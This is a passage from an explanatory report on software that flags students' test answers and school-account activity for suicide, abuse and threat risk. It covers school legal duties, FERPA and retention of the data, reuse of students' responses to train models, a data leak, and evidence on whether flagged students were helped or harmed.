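- For suicidal thoughts, staff keep the student under direct supervision, call 911 if the danger is imminent, and start the district's suicide intervention protocol.
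- For self-harm, they listen without blame, explain that they have to share their concerns, and connect the student with a counselor or other support.
- For threats against others, a behavioral safety team carries out an assessment.
- For physical abuse, they make an immediate report to the state's child abuse hotline where the law requires it.
- For sexual abuse, they do the same, write down only facts, and do not question the student beyond the initial disclosure.

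Oregon staff contact caregivers "if appropriate" in cases of bullying, depression and trauma. The instructions on abuse do not include contacting caregivers. In cases of suicidal thoughts, whether staff contact caregivers depends on the district's suicide prevention plan.

Jordan's rule is simpler, because the school always tells the parents, even about a joke. State law requires less. Under the Utah Code's *Parental notification of certain incidents and threats required* (2024), a school must notify a parent when a student threatens suicide, and must notify the parents of everyone involved in certain incidents, such as bullying or hazing. The school must also give parents information on limiting the student's access to firearms and medication. Limiting that access is a strong practical reason to call home about suicide, because the parents usually control what is in the house. This reason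 does not apply to a joke, and it applies poorly to an answer such as "My dad beats me", for which Jordan's memo makes no exception.

### When the law requires someone to act

Every American state requires school staff to report suspected child abuse. Staff generally need only a reasonable suspicion, whether it comes from a conversation, a bruise or a test answer. Oregon's training slides therefore treat a district that receives an alert as a mandatory reporter. Jordan's administrators have the same kind of duty under state law, although Jordan's memo does not mention abuse reports.

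For suicide, the duty comes largely from negligence law, because reporting laws mainly cover harm that someone else does to a child. The leading case is the Supreme Court of Maryland's *Eisel v. Board of Education* (1991). Nicole Eisel, a 13-year-old middle school student in Montgomery County, told friends in the week before her death that she intended to kill herself. According to her father's complaint, some of them told a school counselor, who told Nicole's own counselor. The two counselors questioned Nicole, who denied it, and they did not tell her parents. She died in a public park on a school holiday, in an apparent murder-suicide pact with another girl.

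A trial judge dismissed the father's lawsuit, ruling that the counselors had no legal duty to intervene. Maryland's highest court reversed that decision and held that school counselors must use reasonable means to try to prevent a suicide once they are on notice that a student intends it. Education Week (1994) reported that no court had previously found such a duty for school counselors.

The court weighed the burden on the counselors against the harm and found the burden slight, since the father claimed only that someone should have telephoned him. It acknowledged that most reports of suicidal talk might not lead to a death, but said the harm is so grave that "even a relatively remote possibility of a suicide may be enough" to create a duty. It also reasoned that Nicole's denial did not necessarily end the danger, because a teenager is more likely to confide in a friend than in a counselor.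 A school that closes an automated alert as soon as the student says "I was joking" would be taking a similar risk.

An alert is also better proof of notice than the plaintiff had in *Eisel*. The counselors in that case disputed that anyone had told them about Nicole before she died. California's system records the email address of the person who acknowledged each case and the date and time, so a district could hardly claim that it had not been notified.

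Two of the seven judges agreed with the result of the ruling but thought the majority had described the duty too broadly. The court did not find the counselors negligent. It sent the case back to the lower court for a trial, according to the American School Counselor Association's *Student Suicide*. The duty applied to counselors, whose work the court thought had "therapeutic overtones", and it is uncertain whether a court would extend it to a test coordinator.

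Courts elsewhere have been more cautious. In a New Hampshire case described by Phi Delta Kappan, the state's supreme court held that a school's general duty of care did not include a special duty to prevent a student's suicide. The staff had warned the family about the boy's threats, which is probably what the Maryland court would have wanted. Delaware's supreme court found no special relationship between a school and a student who died away from school property. But Courthouse News reported that the court revived the family's lawsuit because state education regulations had the force of law, and a school that broke them could be negligent for that reason alone.

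The Delaware reasoning gives schools some reason to be careful about the deadlines they adopt. A district memo like Jordan's probably lacks the force of state law, but Utah's notification statute is state law, so a Utah school that ignored a confirmed suicide threat might face the same argument.

### Should alerts go straight to parents?

Carolyn Stone, who chaired the ethics committee of the American School Counselor Association, thinks counselors should not receive software alerts at all. In *Assessments and Third-Party Software Alerts for Suicide Ideation* (2018), which discusses account monitoring, she described a counselor who arrived at work the morning after the school handed out devices and found about a dozen notices headed "Urgent", some of them 14 hours old. The counselor was supposed to assess each student's risk of suicide.

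Stone proposes that the company send the alert directly to the parents, with details of what the student did and where to find help. She argues that a counselor who spends the day on a list of 12 students, many of them false positives, can't do much for the hundreds of others. She also worries about trust, because students who learn that their counselor has seen their searches may think of the counselor as a disciplinarian, even if the alert came from an innocuous research paper.

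Stone's other reason is that the counselor's assessment adds little. She holds that a counselor must call the parents whenever there is any possibility of suicide, and must never tell them that the risk is low, because suicidal students often say whatever will end the conversation. If the school has to call home in every case, the alert might as well go straight to the parents. Her standard is stricter than the Maryland court's, since she writes that a remote possibility "is" enough for a duty, where the court wrote only that it "may be" enough.

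Practice in at least one district is looser than Stone's standard. A school counselor in Vancouver, Washington, told Bryan and Lurye that three or four Gaggle alerts arrived each month and that the district contacted parents immediately in about half the cases. The counselor's caseload is also far lighter than the 12 names in a day in Stone's example, which came from the first night of a new system. Gaggle's reviewers now remove many false alarms before a school sees them.

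The workload argument is even weaker for tests. Cambium sent about 22,000 alerts in 2022–23 and reaches nearly a third of American students. With roughly 50 million children in public schools, that is one or two alerts a year for a school of 1,000. A counselor can handle that many and can find out whether the student was writing fiction before a parent receives a frightening message.

Sending test alerts directly to parents would also be hard to arrange. The testing vendor knows the student's identity and school, but it has no obvious need for a parent's phone number, and providing one would give the company more family data. More seriously, some alarming responses are about the parents. An automatic message home would warn an abuser that the child had told someone, before anyone had called the hotline. Stone's proposal covers only suicide alerts, but a single test answer can mention both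 suicide and abuse. A school employee should therefore read the response before it goes home, though the delay should be hours at most.

### Does being able to look create a duty to look?

The duty in *Eisel* begins when a counselor has notice of a student's intent. A school that never scans its students' writing may have no notice, and so no such duty. Once it installs the software, each alert puts it on notice. School lawyers could therefore reasonably see the software as a source of liability as well as protection, though vendors tend to present it the opposite way. Gaggle's chief executive told Bryan and Lurye that if a student's exploration on a school device turns into something like a threat, "the school's going to be held liable".

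The Idaho Supreme Court's *Brooks v. Logan* (1995) is the closest case on whether a school has to read students' ordinary classroom writing. Jeffrey Brooks, a 14-year-old, kept a journal for his English class. He told his teacher, Laura Logan, that he couldn't express himself fully if she was going to read it. She wrote back that she would check the entries only for dates and length. The journal contained some allusions to death and depression but no definite statement that he was considering suicide. He killed himself the following January, and his parents sued.

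The court distinguished between choosing a policy and responding to a particular child. It held the district immune from any claim that it should have set up a suicide prevention program or trained its teachers, because elected bodies have to weigh the costs and benefits of such programs. The immunity did not cover the decision whether to seek help once a teacher knows a student is having suicidal thoughts, because that is a matter of practical judgment, not policy. By the same reasoning, a district would not be liable for deciding against response screening, but it could not ignore an alert it had received.

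Logan said she had kept her promise and read the journal only after Jeffrey's death, but his parents disputed this. The judges left a jury to decide whether she had read the entries earlier and, if so, whether she could have detected suicidal thoughts in them. They did not hold that a teacher who collects a journal must read it. One judge, dissenting in part, quoted the relevant passages and argued that an English teacher was not trained to recognize mental illness in them. Later law has superseded the decision, so it is useful for its reasoning but not as a guide to current Idaho law.

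A school can also take on a duty by volunteering to help. The Idaho court said a person who undertakes to help someone must use reasonable care, but found that Logan's past help to other troubled students was not such an undertaking. A district that tells families it screens every essay for signs of suicide has gone further than Logan did. If it then left alerts unread over a holiday, a family could argue that it had promised help and provided it carelessly. Neither the Maryland case nor the Idaho case involved a screening program, so this argument is untested.

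Stone considered the related case of a district that buys monitoring software and switches off the self-harm alerts. She thought a lawsuit over that choice would be weak, because the family would have to show that the school's inaction caused the student's death, but she doubted that any district would want to test it. This probably explains much of how districts behave, since even a weak lawsuit over a child's suicide is terrible for a school, and families hardly ever sue over an unnecessary meeting.

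California's rules for test supervisors show that a duty to act on alarming responses need not include a duty to search for them. ETS's *Sensitive Responses* bars the adults who supervise the state's English proficiency test from reviewing students' answers or scratch paper. If they come across an alarming response by accident, they must pass it on at once and may have to report it as suspected abuse. The law on abuse reports works in much the same way for any teacher. Being able to read students' work does not by itself create a duty to monitor it, at least on these authorities, but reading it nearly always creates a duty to act.

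### What federal law lets the school share

FERPA, the federal student privacy law, covers schools and education agencies that receive federal money. Hurkadli and Stewart point out in *As surveillance grows, student privacy protections lag* that the law restricts the disclosure of information from education records but does not regulate how a school collects that information. It therefore does little to determine whether a school may scan an essay.

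An alert almost certainly becomes an education record, because it is about one student and is kept by an education agency or someone acting for one. California's alert file contains a student's identification number, grade and exact words, and ETS keeps it for the state's testing program. The Jordan district's log entry is even more clearly an education record.

Under what lawyers call the school-official exception, school officials can read the alert without anyone's consent if they have a "legitimate educational interest" in the record. The school defines that phrase and must tell parents its definition every year. According to the Texas School Safety Center's *School Behavioral Threat Assessment Toolkit*, such officials typically include teachers, counselors and administrators. Federal rules also let a school treat a contractor as an official if the contractor does work that school staff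 would otherwise do and the school controls its use of the records. Account monitoring companies generally rely on this rule. A testing vendor usually works for the state, whose access rests partly on a separate exception for auditing and evaluating education programs.

The exception is broad enough to cover a counselor who will talk to the student. A whole department seems less likely to have a legitimate interest in the text of an alert, and a school that wanted to protect the student could define legitimate interest narrowly.

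Schools usually need the parents' consent to share a flagged response with people outside the school system, such as police officers or doctors, unless an exception applies. The most relevant exception covers health and safety emergencies. According to the U.S. Department of Education's *When is it permissible to utilize FERPA’s health or safety emergency exception*, the disclosure must be necessary to protect someone and relate to an actual, impending or imminent emergency. The exception lasts only as long as the emergency and generally does not allow a blanket release of student information.

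Schools still have a lot of discretion. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) lets them consider "the totality of the circumstances" in deciding whether there is an "articulable and significant threat". The U.S. Department of Education's *What does “articulable and significant threat” mean?* explains that an official must be able to say what the threat is, based on the information available at the time, and must record the disclosure. The threat may be of serious harm to the student or to others. The official may then share the information with anyone who could use it to help protect the person in danger. The department will not find a violation if the school had a rational basis for its decision, so an honest mistake about an ambiguous essay would probably be lawful.

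If a student writes in an essay that he has his father's gun and will use it tomorrow, a principal could send that passage to the police immediately. A standing arrangement to copy every alert to the police would be hard to justify, because most alerts involve no emergency and nobody would have judged the threat in each case. Campus Technology's *Best Practices for the Release of Data Under FERPA During School Emergencies* (2019) describes guidance from the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit group, that makes the same distinction between specific, articulable threats and general surveillance programs. The emergency exception permits disclosure but does not require it, so any obligation to call someone has to come from other law, such as the abuse-reporting statutes or *Eisel*.

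FERPA lets parents inspect the record within 45 days of asking and request a correction if it is inaccurate or misleading, for example if a ghost story has produced an entry about violence. These rights pass to the student at 18. The right to inspect also weakens Oregon's "if appropriate" rule, because a school that decides not to call a parent about an alert may still have to show them the flagged text if they later ask for the child's records. The law covers a district spreadsheet, but not a counselor's private notes that are shared with nobody.

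Parents have little recourse when a school violates FERPA. They cannot sue under the law and must instead complain to the federal education department. Hurkadli and Stewart say the Trump administration has been moving, closing or redeploying offices, including the department's student privacy office.

### State laws and how long the record lasts

State laws do more to restrict the companies. California's student privacy law, SOPIPA, forbids education technology companies to sell students' information, use it for targeted advertising, or build student profiles for non-educational purposes. At least 20 other states have similar laws, according to Hurkadli and Stewart. In those states, a vendor could not lawfully sell a list of depressed teenagers to an advertiser, but it could keep the alerts for the school, since that is the service the school bought.

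Rules that took effect in 2025 under COPPA, the federal children's online privacy law, restrict how long commercial services may keep the data of children under 13. The law does not bind public schools or protect teenagers, who probably write a large share of the alarming responses.

Minnesota has the strictest limits on account monitoring. A 2022 law there bars schools and technology companies from accessing students' activity on school-issued devices, including web browsing, with exceptions for matters such as an imminent threat. Hurkadli and Stewart don't discuss how the law applies to tests. It is presumably aimed mainly at other activity, since a student who submits an answer for scoring has handed it over for someone to read.

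The procedures for test alerts contain little about deletion. When a California district closes a case, the system archives it, and staff can still find it by searching. Anyone who opens one of a student's cases also sees the student's other cases listed below it. Coordinators can export a year's incidents to an Excel file. ETS's instructions describe these features but give no date for deleting the student's words. Oregon's training slides set a three-year retention period for parents' test opt-out forms, but none for the spreadsheets districts use to track crisis alerts.

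Utah law requires a school to document that it told parents about a student's suicide threat. The Canyons School District's *Record of Parent Notification of Student Threat or Incident* (2018) requires only the names of the student and parent, the date, how the school notified the parent, and which employee did so. The form does not need to reproduce what the student wrote. Students can get a copy of the record and, unusually, can have it expunged on request after they graduate from high school.

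The right may not cover false alarms. It applies to records of suicide threats and of incidents such as bullying, but the Jordan district also logs alerts that raised no concern, and an entry about a student who was joking may fit neither category. On a literal reading, that student could have less power to remove the entry than a student who really had threatened suicide. The district could fix this by deleting such entries itself at the end of the school year.

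### Training the next model

Students' alarming answers can also be kept as training data after the case ends. Cambium's 2023 training set contained 25,885 alarming texts. Based on the totals that Ormerod and colleagues report, students wrote 20,409 of them, and the other 5,476 came from online forums and other supplementary sources.

A model trained without real examples would probably miss more students in danger, which is a good reason to reuse these texts. Synthetic examples or forum posts could replace some of them, but adults on a forum do not write like a ten-year-old taking a state test.

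The students probably did not know their writing was being used this way. Ormerod and colleagues do not mention asking students or parents for permission, removing names, or letting anyone withdraw a text. Privacy laws generally allow a company to improve its products with data that no longer identifies anybody. Removing a student's name and number is easy, but a description of what an uncle did on a particular weekend could still identify the child to anyone who knows the family. Deleting those details would remove part of what the model must be trained to recognize.

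Erasing the school's record would not undo this use. A Utah graduate could have the school expunge its file, but the sentence could remain in the company's training set, and deleting it from there would not retrain the model. Hurkadli and Stewart say more generally that deleting data after it has helped train a model may not protect students, and that no clear rules prevent this. California considered stopping companies from using student data to train AI models.

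The model itself poses little risk to any one student. The model Cambium described in 2023 only produces a score, so it cannot repeat a student's words the way a chatbot might. The training file is a bigger concern, since it gathers more than 20,000 of the most distressing things children wrote in tests. States could write into their testing contracts who may open that file, what the company must remove from it, and when it must destroy the originals. They could also tell families that the company reuses students' responses for training.

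### The Vancouver files

In Vancouver, Washington, the way the monitoring company Gaggle stored its alerts put students' privacy at risk. Gaggle saved a screenshot of each piece of activity that set off an alert, and anyone with a link to the screenshot could open it without a password. When reporters from The Seattle Times and The Associated Press asked the school district for records about its use of Gaggle, including what kinds of content the software flagged, the district sent them these links without realizing that no password was needed. Bryan and Lurye reported that the links gave access to almost 3,500 sensitive student documents with the students' names still on them.

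The students had written about depression, suicide, addiction, bullying and eating disorders. The files also contained poems, college essays and role-play sessions with chatbots. In at least six cases, the screenshots may have revealed to school officials that a student was gay, transgender or struggling with gender dysphoria. The district apologized for releasing the documents and said it still needed Gaggle to protect students.

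Gaggle then changed its system so that after 72 hours only people logged into a Gaggle account can open a screenshot. The company said it had already been working on the change. It lets the links work without a login for the first three days because emergency contacts often receive alerts on their phones late at night and have to respond quickly. They do need quick access, but a phone can stay logged in, and three days is a long time to allow for opening an urgent message. The open period also covers the hours when people are most likely to forward the link.

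These files came from account monitoring, which produces far more text than a test and stores it differently. Oregon's emails about test alerts contain only a notice that one is waiting, and staff must log in to a secure inbox to read the text. Copies still spread, because Woodburn's staff enter alerts in a spreadsheet and California's coordinators can save a case as a PDF to send to the people who will help the student. ETS's instructions say that the PDF "can then be password-protected", so the coordinator has to remember to protect it.

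## Are flagged students helped or harmed?

Monitoring helps some flagged students and harms others, but nobody knows how often it does either. School staff describe students who got help because of an alert, while journalists and lawyers describe students whom police arrested or took for psychiatric examination because of one. Almost all of these reports concern account monitoring. Vendors of response screening publish the number of alerts they send, but nobody seems to have published what happened to the students.

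### What school staff have seen

The RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization, published the main study of this question in 2023 and reissued it in its own journal as *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024). Its researchers interviewed dozens of school staff, parents and others about software that scans student accounts for suicide risk. According to K-12 Dive, school staff and health care providers told them the software had found students at imminent risk whom the school's other programs would have missed. The researchers wrote in TIME that one superintendent valued the software because it could identify students whom staff were not yet concerned about.

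These cases are supporters' best evidence because they come from people who dealt with the students, but they can't show how common such cases are. Staff probably remember a rescue better than a month of pointless alerts, and they can't know whether a friend would have spoken up the next day without the alert. RAND's researchers called their work a "preliminary examination", and The Independent reports that they found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks.

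Some individual cases are hard to dismiss. Susan Enfield, superintendent of a district near Seattle, said that after an alert from Gaggle, her district contacted the family of a seven-year-old who had been talking about self-harm. In a letter to U.S. senators, Gaggle (2021) quoted a student's message saying that another girl had hidden something in a school bus seat and had said she was going to do something to a named classmate. An adult who received that message would have to act on it, whatever the software's overall record.

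The closest thing to a count of how often alerts give adults new information is a survey of parents who use MMGuardian, a phone app that parents buy. In *Exploring Parents’ Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts*, Burke, Bettis and colleagues (2025) surveyed 217 parents who had recently received a suicide alert about their child from the app. About 32% had not already known that their child might be at risk. Most of the others had known, and 64% of the children were already in treatment.

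Most of these parents responded well. About three-quarters asked the child directly about suicidal thoughts, and about a third searched the home for dangerous items or locked such items up. Few punished the child, though nearly a third restricted the child's use of a phone or other device. 62% said the alert had improved their overall relationship with the child, and 35% said it had made no difference. But about a quarter thought their child now trusted them less. Burke and colleagues suspect this is more likely when the child did not know how closely the app monitored them, and they warn that such a child may be less willing to ask for help later.

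The results probably make the alerts look more helpful than they are. These parents had chosen to pay for monitoring, the researchers left out those who saw no reason for concern, and nobody asked the children. By contrast, a parent who gets a call from a school administrator about a sentence in a test essay may not have known that anyone was monitoring students' writing.

### How companies count lives saved

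Gaggle monitored 5.2 million students in 2020–21 and recorded more than 142,000 incidents that referred to suicide or self-harm. It judged 8,715 of them to be imminent threats and claimed to have helped save 1,408 lives. According to *Suicide & Self-Harm*, a post on the company's blog (Railton, 2021), Gaggle counted a life as saved if the district told the company so or if the student had written "a clear and definitive plan".

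The second criterion counts every student who writes down a plan as one who would otherwise have died, but very few would have. According to *Evaluating the SOS suicide prevention program*, 5% to 10% of young people in North American surveys said they had attempted suicide in the past year, while the death rate among Americans aged 15 to 19 was 7.3 per 100,000 in 2003. On those figures, roughly 700 or more young people report an attempt for every one who dies.

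Gaggle's total of 1,408 prevented suicides is also implausibly large. At the 2003 rate of 7.3 per 100,000, about 380 of its 5.2 million students would have died by suicide in a year. The rate has risen since then, but Gaggle's students also include young children, who are at much lower risk than teenagers. Even at double the 2003 rate, about 760 students would have died, so Gaggle claimed to have prevented nearly twice as many suicides as would have been expected. The 1,408 are better understood as students in serious distress whom an adult heard about, which is still valuable if help followed.

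Gaggle still publishes such counts. Rountree (2026), the company's head of government relations, told Montana legislators that it had helped save 1,088 lives in 2024–25. Montana's count had risen from 5 to 8 to 17 in three years. Such a count can rise because more schools sign up or because students write more explicitly, even if the number of deaths doesn't change.

GoGuardian uses an even looser definition. In a press release for its product Beacon, GoGuardian (2025) said that it had "prevented an estimated 18,623 students from physical harm" since March 2020. According to a footnote, that figure is the number of at-risk students Beacon alerted schools about. The company therefore counts every student behind an alert as saved from harm, even if the alert was false.

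### The 26% figure

GoGuardian's other claim, that counties using Beacon had lower youth suicide rates, has more serious evidence behind it. *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends* compared 65 counties where schools had used Beacon continuously with 1,236 other counties, using suicide data from 2018 to 2022. The two groups had similar rates before the pandemic. In 2021 and 2022, the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties, and the gap remained after adjustment for region and population.

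The method, called difference-in-differences, takes the change in one group and subtracts the change in the other:

effect = (after − before, Beacon counties) − (after − before, other counties)

Suppose both groups began with 10 deaths per 100,000 young people. If the rate then rose to 11 in the other counties and fell to 8.1 in the Beacon counties, the estimated effect would be (8.1 − 10) − (11 − 10), or 2.9 fewer deaths per 100,000. The rate in the Beacon counties would then be about 26% lower than in the others. Comparing the two groups is much better than looking at the Beacon counties alone, because anything that affected the whole country equally cancels out.

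The comparison does not remove the effects of things that affected the two groups differently. Beacon was not assigned to counties at random, and a district that buys suicide-alert software and keeps paying for it may also hire counselors and train its staff. Counties where schools tried Beacon and gave it up are not among the 65, and Beacon may have worked badly in some of those counties. The period also includes the pandemic, when some schools stayed closed far longer than others.

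The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. A county's deaths include young people who have left school and students in districts that never bought the software. If Beacon covered half of a county's young people, it would have to cut suicides among them by more than 50% to lower the county's rate by 26%. Few prevention programs have achieved a reduction that large.

According to the study, its findings support only limited conclusions about cause. GoGuardian (2025) repeated this caveat in a blog post that May, but added that the findings "strongly suggest" a role for such tools. Its September press release omitted the caveat and listed the 26% figure first under Beacon's "proven track record of helping save lives".

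### Eight deaths, then none

GoGuardian markets its Beacon software with the story of Neosho, a small school district in Missouri. Eight students there died by suicide in four years, a rate almost 30 times the national average, according to GoGuardian's *Beacon's Role in Saving Lives in Neosho Schools*. The district then adopted Beacon and had no suicides for four years. Tracy Clements, who directed the district's counseling services during the crisis and credits the software with helping, now works for GoGuardian.

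A before-and-after comparison like this proves little. By the company's own figures, Neosho had eight deaths in four years, or two a year. If that was 30 times the national average, an average district of Neosho's size would have one suicide every 15 years, or about 0.27 in four years. The probability of no suicides in four years would then be e^−0.27, or about 76%. So if Neosho's suicide rate had returned to the national average, with or without the software, four years without a suicide would have been the most likely result.

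Something in Neosho did change, since a district that kept losing two students a year would almost never go four years without a death. But suicides among young people sometimes come in clusters, and the change may have been the end of one. Districts also tend to buy this kind of software just after their worst years, so the next few years would usually look better even without it. According to GoGuardian's press release, Neosho also ran community programs for students' physical and emotional needs, which may have helped as much as the software or more.

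National trends can also make a local program look successful. The 988 crisis line opened across the United States in July 2022. AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) reports that 35,529 people aged 15 to 34 died by suicide between then and the end of the study period, 11% fewer than the projected 39,901. The drop was larger, at 18.2%, in the states where answered calls had increased most. The Jed Foundation's *New CDC Data Show Youth Suicide Rates Are Declining* also describes a recent national fall, mostly among boys and young men. Any district that bought software around 2021 would likely see some improvement that the software did not cause.

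### What controlled trials have tested

No controlled trial of response screening or account monitoring seems to exist as of late 2026. The Beacon study, which looked at account monitoring, is the only known published comparison of suicide rates with and without the software. RAND's researchers wrote in TIME that no study had followed up flagged students to see whether they were at risk.

In *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors*, Sumner, Ferguson and colleagues (2021) examined 227 young people in schools that used a monitoring program. Those who had set off a severe suicide or self-harm alert were more likely to have experienced cyberbullying and other online risks. Because the alert was the outcome measured, the results concern what happens before an alert and don't show whether anyone benefits afterwards.

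A trial would need about 200 deaths in the comparison group to have a good chance of detecting a 26% reduction from 7.3 deaths per 100,000. That means following nearly three million students in each group for a year. Trials of school programs therefore count suicide attempts, which are far more common.

The largest of them is SEYLE, a European trial that Danuta Wasserman and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2015. The researchers randomly assigned 168 schools in ten countries, with 11,110 students, to one of four groups:

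- In the first group, teachers and other staff learned to recognize students at risk and persuade them to get help.
- In the second, students filled in a questionnaire, and mental health professionals offered an interview to those who scored above a cutoff.
- In the third, students took part in a short course of role-play and discussion about mental health.
- The fourth group, used for comparison, only had educational posters in the classroom.

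A year later, 0.70% of the students who had taken the course reported a new suicide attempt, compared with 1.51% in the poster group (odds ratio 0.45, 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.85). That is about one fewer student attempting suicide for every 120 who took the course. Neither staff training nor professional screening produced a statistically significant reduction.

The screening result is discouraging for automated monitoring. Professionals asked every student direct questions and offered an interview to those who seemed at risk, which is more thorough than waiting for someone to write an alarming sentence. But the trial is an imperfect guide, because it may have been too small to detect a modest benefit and because the researchers counted only new cases. They therefore left out students who had already attempted suicide or had recently been seriously suicidal, the students a good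 alert is most likely to find.

An American program called Signs of Suicide combines lessons with a short questionnaire that students use to screen themselves for depression. *Evaluating the SOS suicide prevention program* followed 4,133 students in nine high schools. Three months later, students randomly assigned to the program reported fewer suicide attempts than students who had not yet taken part. Because everyone in the program got both the lessons and the questionnaire, the trial can't separate their effects. The program also taught students directly, which monitoring software doesn't do.

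Training requirements for school staff have a weaker record. Shah-Hartman, Greenawalt and colleagues found no link between a state's requirements and changes in its youth suicide rate, in *Associations between youth suicide rates and state school personnel suicide prevention training*. A legal requirement is a crude measure of the training staff receive, and some of that training may still have been good.

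British researchers running a suicide prevention study called MAPSS asked students directly about suicidal thoughts and gave schools the names of those at risk. The schools had to follow up within 24 hours. *Behind the data*, an account of that work, explains that the team held its surveys early in the week and avoided Fridays and the days before holidays, so that no student would have to wait for follow-up. State writing tests share this problem, and a state could schedule them in the same way at almost no cost.

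Response screening also reaches very few students. In 2022–23, Cambium issued about one alert for every 750 students it served. Burke and colleagues cite national figures in which about 20% of high school students had seriously considered suicide. The comparison is rough because state tests mostly cover younger children, but alerts probably reach only one or two in every hundred students who have had such thoughts. Even excellent screening could hardly change a state's suicide rate, so any case for it has to rest on the benefit to the individual students it finds.

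### Hospital and police

In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations, or about one for every seven alerts, according to *Students have been called to the office* from WUSF, a public radio station in Tampa. The district has more than 100,000 students. The hospitalizations took place under the Baker Act, a Florida law that lets the authorities require a psychiatric examination of someone who appears dangerous to themselves or others.

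Whether these hospitalizations helped the students depends on what the doctors found. If most of the 72 students were about to harm themselves, the alerts may have done more good in Polk County than anywhere else on record. If the doctors sent most of them home the next morning, dozens of children went through a frightening experience needlessly. Sam Boyd, an attorney with the Southern Poverty Law Center, told WUSF that many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging, and that it doesn't help their mental health care. RAND recommended that districts track what happens to students after an alert. Polk County counted the hospitalizations and could next record how many of the students needed further treatment.

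The best-known case of harm took place in Tennessee in August 2023. A 13-year-old girl was joking with friends in a school chat about how they called her Mexican because of her tan. When someone asked what she was doing on Thursday, she wrote that "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's". Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her before the school day ended. According to her family's lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her and held her overnight, and her parents could not see her until the next day. A court put her under house arrest for eight weeks, ordered a psychological evaluation and sent her to an alternative school for 20 days.

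Her mother, Lesley Mathis, called the comment wrong and stupid but said it was clearly not a threat. She blamed technology that picks up "random words" without their context. Jeff Patterson, Gaggle's chief executive, said the system had not been used properly. He wished the adults had seen the comment as "a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment".

State law made a teachable moment less likely. Lurye noted in her Associated Press investigation that a Tennessee law passed in 2023 requires schools to report any threat of mass violence against a school to the police immediately. An administrator who feared that the message was such a threat could not easily wait. But the law does not require an arrest, a strip search or a night in detention, and the police and the court could have taken the rest of the conversation into account.

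At an arts school in West Palm Beach, Florida, two students typed something threatening about a teacher on a school computer and quickly deleted it. A program called Lightspeed Alert had already flagged it, and staff removed the students from class within minutes. A student who reported on this for the school newspaper told WUSF that an adult could delete such a joke without being arrested. Fast alerts are valuable when someone is in danger, but they also keep students from taking back a stupid remark.

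Police become involved more often outside school hours. RAND's researchers found that many schools automatically send suicide alerts to the local police on weekends and holidays because no staff are available to read them. The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* describes the same practice, with officers going to check on the student. This may be the fastest help available for a student in immediate danger, but an armed officer may also be the first person to ask a depressed teenager about a web search. RAND's researchers were especially worried about violent encounters with students of color. Hurkadli and Stewart note several recorded instances of immigration officers contacting students after monitoring software flagged their activity.

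Test alerts are less likely to go wrong in this way, because they usually arrive on a school day and education officials read them first. Nobody seems to have reported an arrest that began with an answer on a state test, which is mildly reassuring, though no one collects such cases.

### Discipline and outing

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a nonprofit that campaigns for privacy and civil rights, has surveyed American teachers, parents and students about account monitoring for several years. Critics quote its 2022 results most. In schools that used monitoring software, 78% of teachers said it had helped identify students for discipline, and 54% said it had helped connect a student to a counselor, therapist or social worker (Education Week, 2022).

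CDT's *Hidden Harms* (2022) concludes from such answers that schools use monitoring for discipline more often than for safety. The answers don't quite support that, because they give the share of teachers who know of at least one case, not the share of alerts that ended in punishment. A teacher whose school had punished one student and sent 50 to a counselor would answer yes to both questions. Teachers are also probably more likely to hear about a suspension than about a confidential visit to a counselor.

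The survey's definition of monitoring is also very broad. CDT's 2024 version covers any technology that tracks students' online activity, including when they log in and what is on their screens during class. Some of the discipline was therefore probably for things unrelated to suicide or violence, such as playing games in class. Still, the software sometimes leads to punishment when a student needs care. A teacher told RAND's researchers that the school had suspended a student with a mental health problem instead of sending the student to a counselor.

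Outing, which means revealing that someone is gay or transgender without their consent, harms a student as soon as the wrong person reads the text. In CDT's 2022 survey of 400 students in grades nine to 12, 13% of those at schools with monitoring, or at most about 52 students, said the software had outed them or another student they knew. The figure is hard to interpret because one outed student may have dozens of acquaintances who could each truthfully say yes. The share of students whom the software has outed must be well below 13%, but the files from Vancouver, Washington, suggest that outing does happen.

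Part of the cause was the list of words the software searched for. RAND's researchers cite reports that it flagged LGBTQ students' searches at disproportionate rates, and a 2023 study in which monitoring programs flagged searches about Malcolm X and the Gay Men's Chorus of Washington. Gaggle said in January 2023 that it would stop flagging words such as "gay" and "lesbian", according to the education news site The 74. That should mean fewer students are flagged only for their identity. It does not help a student who writes that she wants to die and is afraid to tell her parents she is gay, because an alert about the risk of suicide will usually include what she wrote about being gay. If the school then phones her parents and reads them the message, it outs her to them.

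Later surveys suggest some improvement. *Out of Step* (Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel, 2025) reports a CDT survey of 1,316 students in grades nine to 12, 1,006 teachers and 1,028 parents. It found that round-the-clock monitoring and police involvement had both declined since 2022, but schools were still disciplining students because of the software, and LGBTQ students still suffered more of the harm. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), which reports CDT's survey for the following school year, again found that the harms persisted.

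Other groups of students may also be at greater risk of police contact. Education Week (2023) reported that in CDT's 2023 survey, special education teachers and teachers in schools with federal funding for low-income students were more likely than other teachers to know of a student whom police had contacted because of a flag. This could mean that the software flags these students more often, or that their schools call the police more readily. A district can't tell which from the survey, and it would need a different remedy for each.

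### When there is nobody to help

An alert can help only if someone has time to respond to it. Benjamin Boudreaux, an AI ethics researcher who co-wrote the RAND study, told The Independent that if a school doesn't have enough mental health counselors, "issuing more alerts is not actually going to improve suicide prevention". In a national survey of 1,019 school principals in October 2024, about 40% said it was hard to ensure that students received appropriate care, and 38% said it was easy. 72% of principals said their school typically offered in-person treatment to students it identified with anxiety or depression, according to Education Week (2025).

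False alarms take up counselors' time. Officials in Lawrence, Kansas, dismissed roughly 800 Gaggle alerts in ten months. If each alert took half an hour to read, investigate and record, the total was 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work. A count of lives saved leaves out the students who lost that time with a counselor, including those who would have sought help on their own and found no counselor available. Test alerts are too few to take up much of a counselor's time.

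### The software or the adults?

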